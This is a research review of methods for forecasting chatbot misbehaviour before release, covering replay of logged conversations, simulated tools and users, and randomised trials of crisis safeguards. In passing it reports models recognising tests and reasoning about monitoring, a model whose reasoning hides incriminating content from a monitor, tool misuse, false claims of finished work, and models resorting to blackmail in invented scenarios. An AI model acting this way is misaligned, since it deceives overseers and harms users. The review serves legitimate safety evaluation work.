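With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. The team thinks the most likely cause is that it generated replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since fixed. Tool misuse is also likely to depend on how the tool works offline.

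This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. A service can also check the environment before a release by replaying the old model on its own prefixes and comparing the results with the log. It can't know the prefix error until the new model has users.

The prefix error was small for models that succeeded one another within months and did similar things. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming it would stay small after a big change in a model's capabilities. For example, a chatbot that gained a long-term memory might draw more personal conversations than any in the log.

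Older prefixes may also have added to the error. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 measurements began on 12 March. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this, but the team now thinks using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

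### Rare harms and the grader's mistakes

After GPT-5.1's release, the team established that the audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking beforehand, but this is only one misbehaviour, and a fairly common one.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real traffic found nothing new. Under the assumptions described earlier (the audit notices any kind of misbehaviour with at least ten cases, and there are at most ten new kinds), its detection threshold is the lowest rate θ that satisfies

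$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10\big) \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

The threshold is about 0.003%. Under the same rule, a simulation with 200,000 replies would have a threshold of about 0.01%, or one reply in 10,000.

OpenAI gives a much lower limit and does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation with 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and often none. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not appear. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prefixes where trouble is likely, then correcting for it. The correction is again inverse probability weighting, with sampling probabilities that the evaluator chooses and therefore knows. Oversampling cannot help if a new feature creates a risk that no old prefix would trigger.

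At such low rates, even rare false alarms by the grader matter. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would add ten cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate for self-harm, extremism or the reinforcement of delusions. Comparing simulated and real replies after release would not expose these errors, because the same grader labels both. A close match shows that the simulation predicted the grader's flags, but only human review can show how many were right.

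### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay should reduce this problem because the prefixes come from real people. To check this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought its alignment was being tested and for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

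| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Many of the real conversations classified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The traditional evaluations had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions.

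On the two measures of reasoning, replay produced less awareness than real use. According to a reply to a reader's question on the forum post by Williams and colleagues, awareness can be triggered by a tool that returns an error, or by a file that has changed since the model last looked at it. The person replying suggested that this is why replay without simulated tools shows less awareness than the live product.

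If so, a replay that leaves out unexpected tool failures may underestimate misbehaviour as well as awareness. According to the paper, such failures often lead to misbehaviour.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but has said little about how accurate they were. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used conversations with GPT-5.4 to predict that graders would flag about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies for harassment. This figure is for the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the product because other safeguards would stop some replies.

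The company called the method experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than the other. Such a difference would distort even a comparison between two replays.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulation had changed too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It forecast a harassment rate of 0.0086% for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure, but the same replay found no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the gap between the two system cards therefore probably comes from changes in the measurement or the traffic, so readers should not compare rates across cards.

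The newer card compares replays of both models, as recommended above. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed replies about mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Only these changes were significant at the 10% level, with no correction for testing several categories. Among ten categories with no real changes, one would be expected to reach significance by chance. The environment had improved, though, with a median error of 1.2-fold when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations.

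For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI replayed tasks that its employees had given to Codex, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated the severity of each result. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar set of 50,319 tasks, it flagged GPT-6 Sol 42 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 66 times.

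These differences are too large to be mostly chance, but there are two other reasons for caution. The first is that the newer models more often showed signs of recognising the test. These signs appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the result, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

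The other concern is the monitor, which judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The evidence comes largely from tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, so the effect on ordinary coding tasks may be small. Human reviewers could measure this effect by checking a sample of unflagged tasks from both models.

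OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparison of any of these later forecasts with the rates after release. No other developer seems to have published forecasts of this kind.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for those logs. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT.

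The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for estimating roughly which misbehaviours are common, but not for deciding whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat prompts also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though no such behaviour existed when people wrote the prompts. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal faults that are new to the model being tested.

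For six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, Sheahan and Carroll put the estimates' errors at about 37 times those in other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, unless they calculated the two figures differently. WildChat has few conversations involving tools or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

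Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Public prompts allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Since Petri targets more serious misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both methods may partly measure general quality.

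They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

### Anthropic's prefilled conversations

Anthropic replays real conversations for a different purpose, to test whether a model can recover from a bad start. It takes conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that users shared through a feedback button, and has a newer version of Claude continue them, a method it calls "prefilling". The earlier replies came from older versions of Claude, which sometimes handled the situation badly. The newer model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

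Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had scored almost the same, 98.6% and 97.2%, on an easier test that used single invented messages showing a clear risk.

However, this result does not show that Opus 4.5 fails 9% of users in distress, because people who press a feedback button are not a random sample of users. Nobody knows how likely each conversation was to end up in the test, so reweighting cannot correct for the selection. Anthropic also ran the test without Claude's usual system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Deployment Simulation's prefixes also contain an older model's replies, but a random sample includes bad starts only as often as they occur in the sampled traffic.

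The choice of conversations can reverse a ranking. In a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those that had gone wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training had emphasised pushing back, which users sometimes find excessive.

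## Experiments on how far a replayed conversation departs from a live one

Replay regenerates a single reply. But people react to what a chatbot writes, so a safeguard that changes the third turn of a conversation also changes the fourth, and the rest of the log may no longer show how the conversation would have gone.

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that they feel hopeless, then asks on turn three how much of their medication would be dangerous. In the log, the old model answers, and the user then asks about mixing the pills with alcohol. A new model instead refuses and gives a helpline number. The user might now rephrase the question as research for a novel, close the app, or call the helpline. The logged question about alcohol doesn't fit any of these.

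Suppose 50 out of 100 such users rephrase, 30 leave and 20 seek help, and the new model answers 10 of the 50 who rephrase. Replaying turn three would produce no unsafe replies, even though 10 of the 100 users would end up with dangerous information. Giving the new model the logged fourth message would not reveal this either, because it only tests how the model responds to a user who continues as if they had received an answer.

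To test more than one reply in a conversation, an evaluator can keep the logged user messages or simulate new ones. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing systems that choose which model answers each message, offers both options. Its static track gives every system the same recorded conversations. In its interactive track, a simulated user reads the chosen model's reply and then writes the next message or ends the conversation. The static track doesn't capture how users would react to each system's replies, and the interactive track's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated user is.

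### Forking the runs of software agents

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a log stops applying when a different model takes over. The study used software agents, which issue a command, read the computer's output and choose the next command. Here it is the computer that reacts, instead of a user. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model tries to fix a real software bug from a public test set, SWE-bench Verified, in at most 50 steps.
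2. The experimenter picks a point 30% or 70% of the way through the run and rebuilds the computer's state by running the earlier commands again.
3. A different model continues from that point.
4. As a control, the original model also continues from that point.

The control is necessary because a model may produce different outputs from the same input, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Rebuilding the state introduced little error, as only one of 11,702 repeated commands returned a different status code from the original.

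The two models were small models from the open-weight Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The study consisted of about 900 runs. In the table, "commands changed" is the number of edits needed to turn the original list of later commands into the new one, divided by the length of the longer list. "States still valid" is the share of the original run's later steps that came before the first difference.

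| Switch | Point of switch | Commands changed: control | Commands changed: switch | States still valid: control | States still valid: switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

Switching models changed 61% to 94% of the later commands. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the logged states remained valid, and about three-quarters of early switches changed the command at the first step.

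In a control where the small model took over from itself early in a run, only 27% of the states remained valid, so the switch to the large model accounts for only part of the drop to 3%. The clearest evidence that switching models matters comes from the large model, which repeated itself much more closely. An early switch from it to another model cut the valid share from 74% to 8%. These measures count any difference in a command's text, even if two commands do the same thing, so they probably overstate how much the agents' work differed.

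Gonuguntla then tested whether a log could be used to predict the result of a switch. The prediction was whatever had happened when the second model did the whole task alone. It matched the actual result in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. In three cases the switched run fixed the bug when the prediction was failure, and in two others it failed when the prediction was success. The prediction was therefore wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

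Five cases are very few, and the count leaves out two runs in which a switch to the smaller model lost a fix and the log correctly predicted failure. The evidence that switching changes outcomes is similarly thin. Five switched runs had a different result from the original run, compared with none of 359 controls, but these five came from only three tasks. If switches and controls were equally likely to change a task's result, the changes in all three tasks would occur in switched runs one time in eight.

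Each set of runs covered 30 tasks, and the original models solved at most 3% of them. A more capable pair of models might reach the same correct fix by different routes, and an evaluator could then predict success well from the log despite the changed commands. The study shows that logged steps quickly stop applying, but it doesn't measure how often this would lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model or safeguard.

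Its controls are worth copying in any test of a safeguard. An evaluator who continues each conversation with and without a refusal should also continue it a second time without one. Otherwise, they may attribute to the refusal a difference that would have appeared anyway.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage that the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the results of its tool calls. They used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with Codex, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

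- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the team tested seemed to help on its own.

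The team had used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, alternating between the two. This made the judge harder to fool, but the simulator's instructions may also have been tuned to this particular judge. A different judge might detect flaws that this one missed.

Even a perfect judge would say little about rare harms. Suppose a share d of real sessions contain a harmful action, no simulated session does, and the two are otherwise identical. The judge can identify the real session when it contains the harmful action and must guess in all other cases, so it picks the simulated one with probability

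$$\frac{1-d}{2}$$

If d is 1%, this is 49.5%, which is exactly the reported result. A simulation could therefore get this result while missing every case of a harm that occurs in 1% of sessions. OpenAI's graders found each tracked kind of misbehaviour in well under 1% of ChatGPT's replies.

The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. If the judge could barely tell two different models apart, it may not be sensitive to the differences in behaviour that an evaluator cares about. It could also detect differences that don't matter to the evaluator. For example, a simulator that formats dates wrongly would be easy to spot but might still reproduce the real rate of harm.

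Comparing rates of misbehaviour directly is a better test. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, Williams and colleagues found that it misbehaved about as often as in the real sessions. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case, because a model that repeats much of its earlier work can reuse many recorded results. They note that the original session is less useful when a new model takes a substantially different path. In Gonuguntla's runs, that usually happened at the first command after an early switch.

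### Whether simulated users react like real ones

In a chat, the evaluator has to simulate the user. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this, using conversations from WildChat. They gave nine models a real user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked for the user's next message or a prediction that the user would stop there. They tried 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations and compared the results with what the users had done, using 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

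The simulated messages resembled the real ones only weakly, but human annotators did little better on most measures. Part of the difficulty, then, is that a person could say many things next. An evaluator only needs to get the mix of reactions right across many people, not predict each person's message.

The simulators failed to predict when users would leave. In the real data, 62% of the conversations ended after the chatbot's first reply, but the models continued between 87% and 99% of the time. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false endings, ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, compared with 0.55 for a coin toss and 0.60 for the human annotators. Changing the prompt made no significant difference.

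This matters for refusals because leaving is one of the main ways users react to them. In the example above, suppose the evaluator replaces the 30 users who leave with simulated users who rephrase their question. If the model still answers a fifth of the rephrased questions, the evaluator would count 16 users who got dangerous information instead of 10.

Most of the models in that study date from 2024. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used more recent ones and asked whether simulated users change their behaviour when the chatbot does. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, then used a language model to judge whether the next message pushed back. The table covers only users who replied.

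| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Opus pushed back about twice as often as real users, but it reacted to the chatbot's stance. Luna's overall rate of pushback was closer to that of real users, but it didn't change when the chatbot challenged Luna. Comparing a chatbot with and without a safeguard requires an accurate estimate of the difference in pushback between the two versions, because a constant excess would cancel out.

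Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the chatbot was correct. Luna pushed back against 49% of the chatbot's challenges that a judge considered wrong and 21% of those considered right. Real users pushed back against 24% and 19%, respectively. Luna sometimes corrected the belief of the person it was playing. A simulated user like this might accept a justified refusal too readily.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The chatbot did not challenge users at random, so the real difference of 12.3 points may partly reflect who got challenged. The Claude models covered only about 200 conversations. Huang also tried two other judges, and with one of them there was almost no gap between Luna and real users.

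Studies of task-based conversations also disagree about how far to trust simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. By contrast, *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluation. But success at a task is a different outcome from distress or self-harm, and none of these results shows that simulators react correctly to a crisis response.

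*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulated user more predictable by splitting its work into three steps. One model reads the chatbot's reply, a fixed set of rules decides what the user does next, and a model puts that decision into words. Anyone can inspect the rules, but if they determine how the simulated user reacts to a refusal, the test can't show how real users would react.

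### Rewriting one reply in a mental health conversation

The closest experiment to testing a safeguard mid-conversation is SIM-VAIL, from *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A language model plays a user with a condition such as psychosis, mania or depression and talks to a chatbot for up to ten turns. A grader scores each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour tended to build up over several turns.

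The researchers suspected that the chatbot and the user reinforce each other in a loop. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that a chatbot might simply escalate whatever the user wrote. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) describes two experiments the researchers ran in response.

The researchers found 518 conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7. Only two involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they dropped that chatbot and kept the other 516 conversations. In one experiment, they replaced the user message just before the concerning reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies scored lower, so the user's message did affect how the chatbots replied.

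In the other experiment, which resembles a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the concerning reply to make it safer. The simulated user and the original chatbot then continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from the safer version. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower on average after the safer version. The gap was 0.74, 0.66 and 0.63 points over the following three replies and 0.42 on the fifth. The apparent narrowing was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

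Changing one reply therefore affected the conversation for at least five turns, which a replay of a single reply would miss. But the effect was fairly small on a ten-point scale. The University of Oxford's summary suggests that such interventions could improve the course of an entire conversation, which a five-turn experiment with simulated users cannot establish.

The simulated users' behaviour is the weakest part of the experiment. According to the supplement to the published article, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, each simulated user had instructions to steer the conversation towards a particular goal, such as getting the chatbot to support a risky plan, and these instructions stayed the same after the rewrite. A real person might calm down after a safer reply, which would make the true effect larger, or might leave and ask another chatbot. The researchers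 acknowledge that they would need more realistic simulators to determine how users respond.

Twenty-seven doctors rated the simulated messages for realism, giving an average of 4.14 out of 5. But each doctor saw single exchanges, so the ratings show that the messages sounded plausible, not that people would become calmer or more agitated at the right moments.

### Text that the model would not have written

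The source of the replacement text may also matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of language models in invented scenarios where the models often resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had average effects close to zero.

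The researchers then had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the same point and chose continuations that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. Sentences from elsewhere often fitted poorly, and the model continued as if they were absent or soon contradicted them. In the blackmail scenario, sentences from elsewhere left the nearby reasoning unchanged about a quarter of the time, compared with 11% for the model's own sentences.

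If whole replies work the same way, SIM-VAIL may have underestimated the benefit of a safer reply, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replacements for other chatbots. An evaluator could instead sample many replies from the chatbot itself and continue from a safe one. This inference is tentative because Macar and colleagues changed single sentences of reasoning, with no user to react. SIM-VAIL's estimate may also be low if the safeguard is a retrained model, because the experiment improved only one reply and the unsafe chatbot wrote the later ones. A retrained model would write those too.

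### Why simulating more turns may not improve a forecast

This suggests that simulating several turns should produce better forecasts than regenerating one reply. Williams and colleagues tried this in preliminary chat experiments and found no meaningful improvement. They give no numbers, so it is hard to tell how large an improvement they could have missed, but the result is compatible with conversations diverging quickly.

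The forecast averages over many replies to prefixes sampled from all stages of conversations. Individual conversations can change completely while the overall mix stays the same. Suppose a new model causes 50 users in 1,000 to ask a risky question they otherwise wouldn't have, and stops 50 others from asking one. The log is then wrong about 100 conversations, but it still gives the correct number that contain a risky question. An agent's success at fixing a bug, by contrast, depends on the whole sequence of steps in that particular run.

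The GPT-5 models in the forecasts were also successive versions of one product, so users may have reacted to them in similar ways. Many chats are too short to diverge much. A simulated user who rarely ends the conversation introduces new errors, which could cancel out any gain from simulating the later turns.

These explanations are less reassuring for a safeguard that is meant to change what users do. In the example at the start, the old model's log contains 100 users who ask a risky question on turn four. With the new model, 30 of them leave and 20 seek help, so only 50 ask again. Both changes reduce the number of risky questions, so they do not average out. A replay of the logged fourth turns would contain twice as many risky questions as the new model would face, each preceded by an unsafe answer that the new model would not have given.

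## Randomised experiments combined with logs

A replay cannot record how a real person reacts to a safeguard, and a simulated user's reaction is only a guess. To measure real reactions, a service has to apply the safeguard to some users and not to others, and the comparison is most trustworthy when it chooses them at random.

Randomising when a safeguard appears provides guarantees that resampling an existing log cannot. If software randomly shows a crisis banner with probability 0.9 in each high-risk conversation, the engineers know the propensity exactly and positivity holds by design. Hidden confounding cannot arise, because the random draw is unrelated to the user's mood or how plainly they write.

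Randomisation does not correct a biased grader or recover the messages that are missing when people leave the chat because of a banner. A trial of a banner therefore usually needs an outcome measured outside the conversation, such as people's answers to a follow-up question the next day.

### Designs that withhold little protection

In a randomised trial, the group without the safeguard can be much smaller than the group with it. In the running example, 20% of high-risk conversations end in harm without a banner and 10% with one. If thousands of these conversations have the banner, about 130 without it are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If a service has 10,000 high-risk conversations a month, withholding the banner from 1.3% of them for one month would be enough.

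A developer could also randomise only near the classifier's threshold. For example, everyone with a score above 0.8 would get the banner, nobody below 0.6 would, and a coin flip would decide in between. This design estimates the average effect across scores from 0.6 to 0.8, whereas regression discontinuity estimates the effect at one score. It still doesn't measure the effect on people who have described a plan, because their scores would be well above 0.8 and they would all get the banner.

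A trial that compares two safeguards leaves no user without one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes such a trial on Koko, a peer-support app for mental health. Every user the app flagged as being in crisis saw a list of crisis resources, and a random half also got a short exchange meant to overcome their reluctance to use them. This design can show which safeguard is better, but not whether either is better than none.

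In a staggered rollout, the service gives the banner to a growing random share of users until everyone has it, so no one is permanently denied protection. If the service was going to launch the banner gradually anyway, choosing the order at random doesn't make users worse off. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the banner, so it will miss effects that take months to appear.

### Whether withholding is acceptable

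The objection to withholding the banner is that a company should not deny it to someone who may be suicidal if the company believes it helps. If the banner works as well as in the example, withholding it from 130 people leads to about 13 more cases of harm. Those people may not know they are in an experiment. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed research on their posts, and the app routinely assigned people to different versions. Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much apps should tell users about such experiments, and whether research on vulnerable people should have to promise a larger benefit.

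The belief that a banner helps may be wrong, since it could make someone feel dismissed or afraid of what happens next. Among Koko users who did not expect to use the crisis resources, 42.5% said one reason was that they did not want the police called. If a banner raised the rate of harm in high-risk conversations from 10% to 12%, showing it in 10,000 such conversations a month would cause 200 additional cases. Researchers could not detect this increase from a log in which every high-risk conversation has the banner.

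This reply is persuasive when clinicians disagree about whether a safeguard works, but much less persuasive when good evidence from elsewhere already shows that it works. A trial can limit the harm by stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

### How many conversations a trial needs

For two equal groups with harm rates p₀ and p₁, the usual approximation for the number of conversations in each is

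$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.8})^2 \,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

The z values are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The last column of the table assumes that the service assigns users, rather than individual conversations, to groups, and that each user has ten conversations with a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes.

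| Comparison | Harm rates | Conversations per arm, independent | Conversations per arm, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner or none, high-risk only | 20% and 10% | 200 | 550 |
| Banner or none, all conversations | 2.9% and 1.45% | 1,600 | 4,400 |
| Two safeguards, high-risk only | 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 9,000 |
| Banner or none, rare harm | 10 and 5 per 100,000 | 470,000 | 1.3 million |

The harm rate halves in every row except the third, so the last row needs about 300 times as many conversations as the second only because the harm is rarer. Only a large service could run a trial of that size. The third row compares two safeguards so that nobody is left unprotected, but two reasonable safeguards probably differ by less than a safeguard and no safeguard, and a smaller difference takes more conversations to detect.

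Clustering multiplies the required number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 2.8 here and is the square of the earlier factor for standard errors. Assigning each conversation separately would avoid most of this increase, but a person could then see the banner on Monday and might still remember the hotline number in a conversation without the banner on Thursday.

Assigning whole users does not prevent spillover between users. Someone who saw the banner may pass the number on to a friend in the control group. If control users got half the benefit this way, their harm rate would fall from 2.9% to about 2.2%. The trial would need about 5,300 independent conversations per arm instead of 1,600, and it would still underestimate the banner's effect by half. Spillover can also make a safeguard look better than it is. If a filter blocks a user, they may borrow a friend's unfiltered account,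 which moves the harm into the control group.

Assigning whole groups whose members talk to one another, such as schools or workplaces, limits spillover between arms but requires more conversations. With 500 conversations per workplace, even a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same workplace multiplies the required sample size by about 6. Detecting the fall from 2.9% to 1.45% would then take 9,500 conversations from 19 workplaces in each arm.

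### Published trials

No one seems to have published a randomised trial of a crisis banner or a content filter in a chat service built on a language model. The Koko trial is the nearest equivalent.

Koko randomly assigned 39,450 people as they signed up in August and September 2017. Its classifiers and moderators later flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. Analysing only these people is valid because the app was the same for both groups until the flag, so the treatment could not affect who was flagged. After the flag, the app asked the treatment group how likely they were to use the resources. Anyone who did not answer "very likely" could pick a worry from a menu and read a brief response, for example that fewer than 1% of calls to lifelines lead to a visit from emergency services.

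Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the resources. Of the 652 people who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, a relative increase of 23% (95% interval 3% to 46%). If everyone who did not reply had used nothing, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The groups replied at similar rates, which makes it less likely that missing answers explain the difference.

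The outcome is self-reported, and using a hotline is not the same as avoiding harm. By the formula above, detecting a difference of this size takes about 460 replies per arm, but the trial had about 326. Significant results from small trials tend to overestimate the effect, so the true effect may be smaller. Jaroszewski's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2018) is dated almost 11 months after the last sign-up, so it does not prove that the team chose its analysis before the data existed. However, the main test simply compares two percentages, which leaves little room for choice in the analysis.

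A later trial found a much larger difference. In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) studied people whom social media platforms had flagged and referred to Koko. They randomly assigned each person to receive either the usual hotline number or a one-minute exercise. In the exercise group, 78% reported using the resources they were given, compared with 39% in the hotline group. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had also fallen more in the exercise group, by about a third of a standard deviation. If the exercise offered resources that were easier to use than a phone line, that would explain part of the gap in use.

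Other safety messages have had less effect. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned people who had posted toxic comments online to either a conversation with a chatbot or a control group. It found no significant difference in any outcome, including the toxicity of later comments and whether moderators removed them. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flags problems such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks nearly all of them reported more awareness of AI's potential harms, but the researchers found no clear change in their behaviour, so an evaluation that measured only awareness would have counted the tool as a success.

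Companies run live experiments on chat assistants for other purposes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that a new version of an assistant sent fewer replies about handing the user to a human agent in replay. A live test with 2,674 randomly assigned users confirmed this, as replies that passed a user on at the user's request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The effect on whether users solved their own problems was much less certain, at 5.1 percentage points with an interval from −2 to 12. The gain was smaller in a larger stage of the rollout.

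### A log, a small experiment and a simulator

Logs are confounded but larger than experiments, which are unbiased. Jin and Syrgkanis combine both with replay to estimate how well different models would serve users. They use a large log in which users chose their own models, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that regenerates each model's replies to stored contexts.

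The experiment supplies a scoring rule, the average outcome after reply m in context x:

$$r^*(x, m) = E[Y \mid X = x, M = m, \text{experiment}]$$

The theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis is that the value of model a in context x is the average of these scores over the replies that the simulator draws from it:

$$E[Y(a) \mid X = x] = E_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x, a)}\left[r^*(x, M)\right]$$

Averaging over contexts gives the model's overall value. An invented example for one kind of high-risk message shows the calculation:

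| Reply | Harm after this reply, from the experiment | Old model's replies | Safer model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and gives a helpline | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Only refuses | 10% | 30% | 9% |
| Answers | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| **Expected harm** | | **10%** | **5.8%** |

Besides requiring that the model affects the outcome only through its reply, the theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Randomisation.** The experiment assigns models by chance.
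- **Faithful replay.** The simulator produces each reply as often as the live model would, and produces only replies that could also have occurred in the experiment.
- **Stable outcomes.** For a given context, reply and hidden user state, outcomes follow the same distribution in the log, in the experiment and after release.
- **A single round.** Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state has no influence on the reply.
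- **The same population.** The experiment's contexts match those in which the service will use the model.

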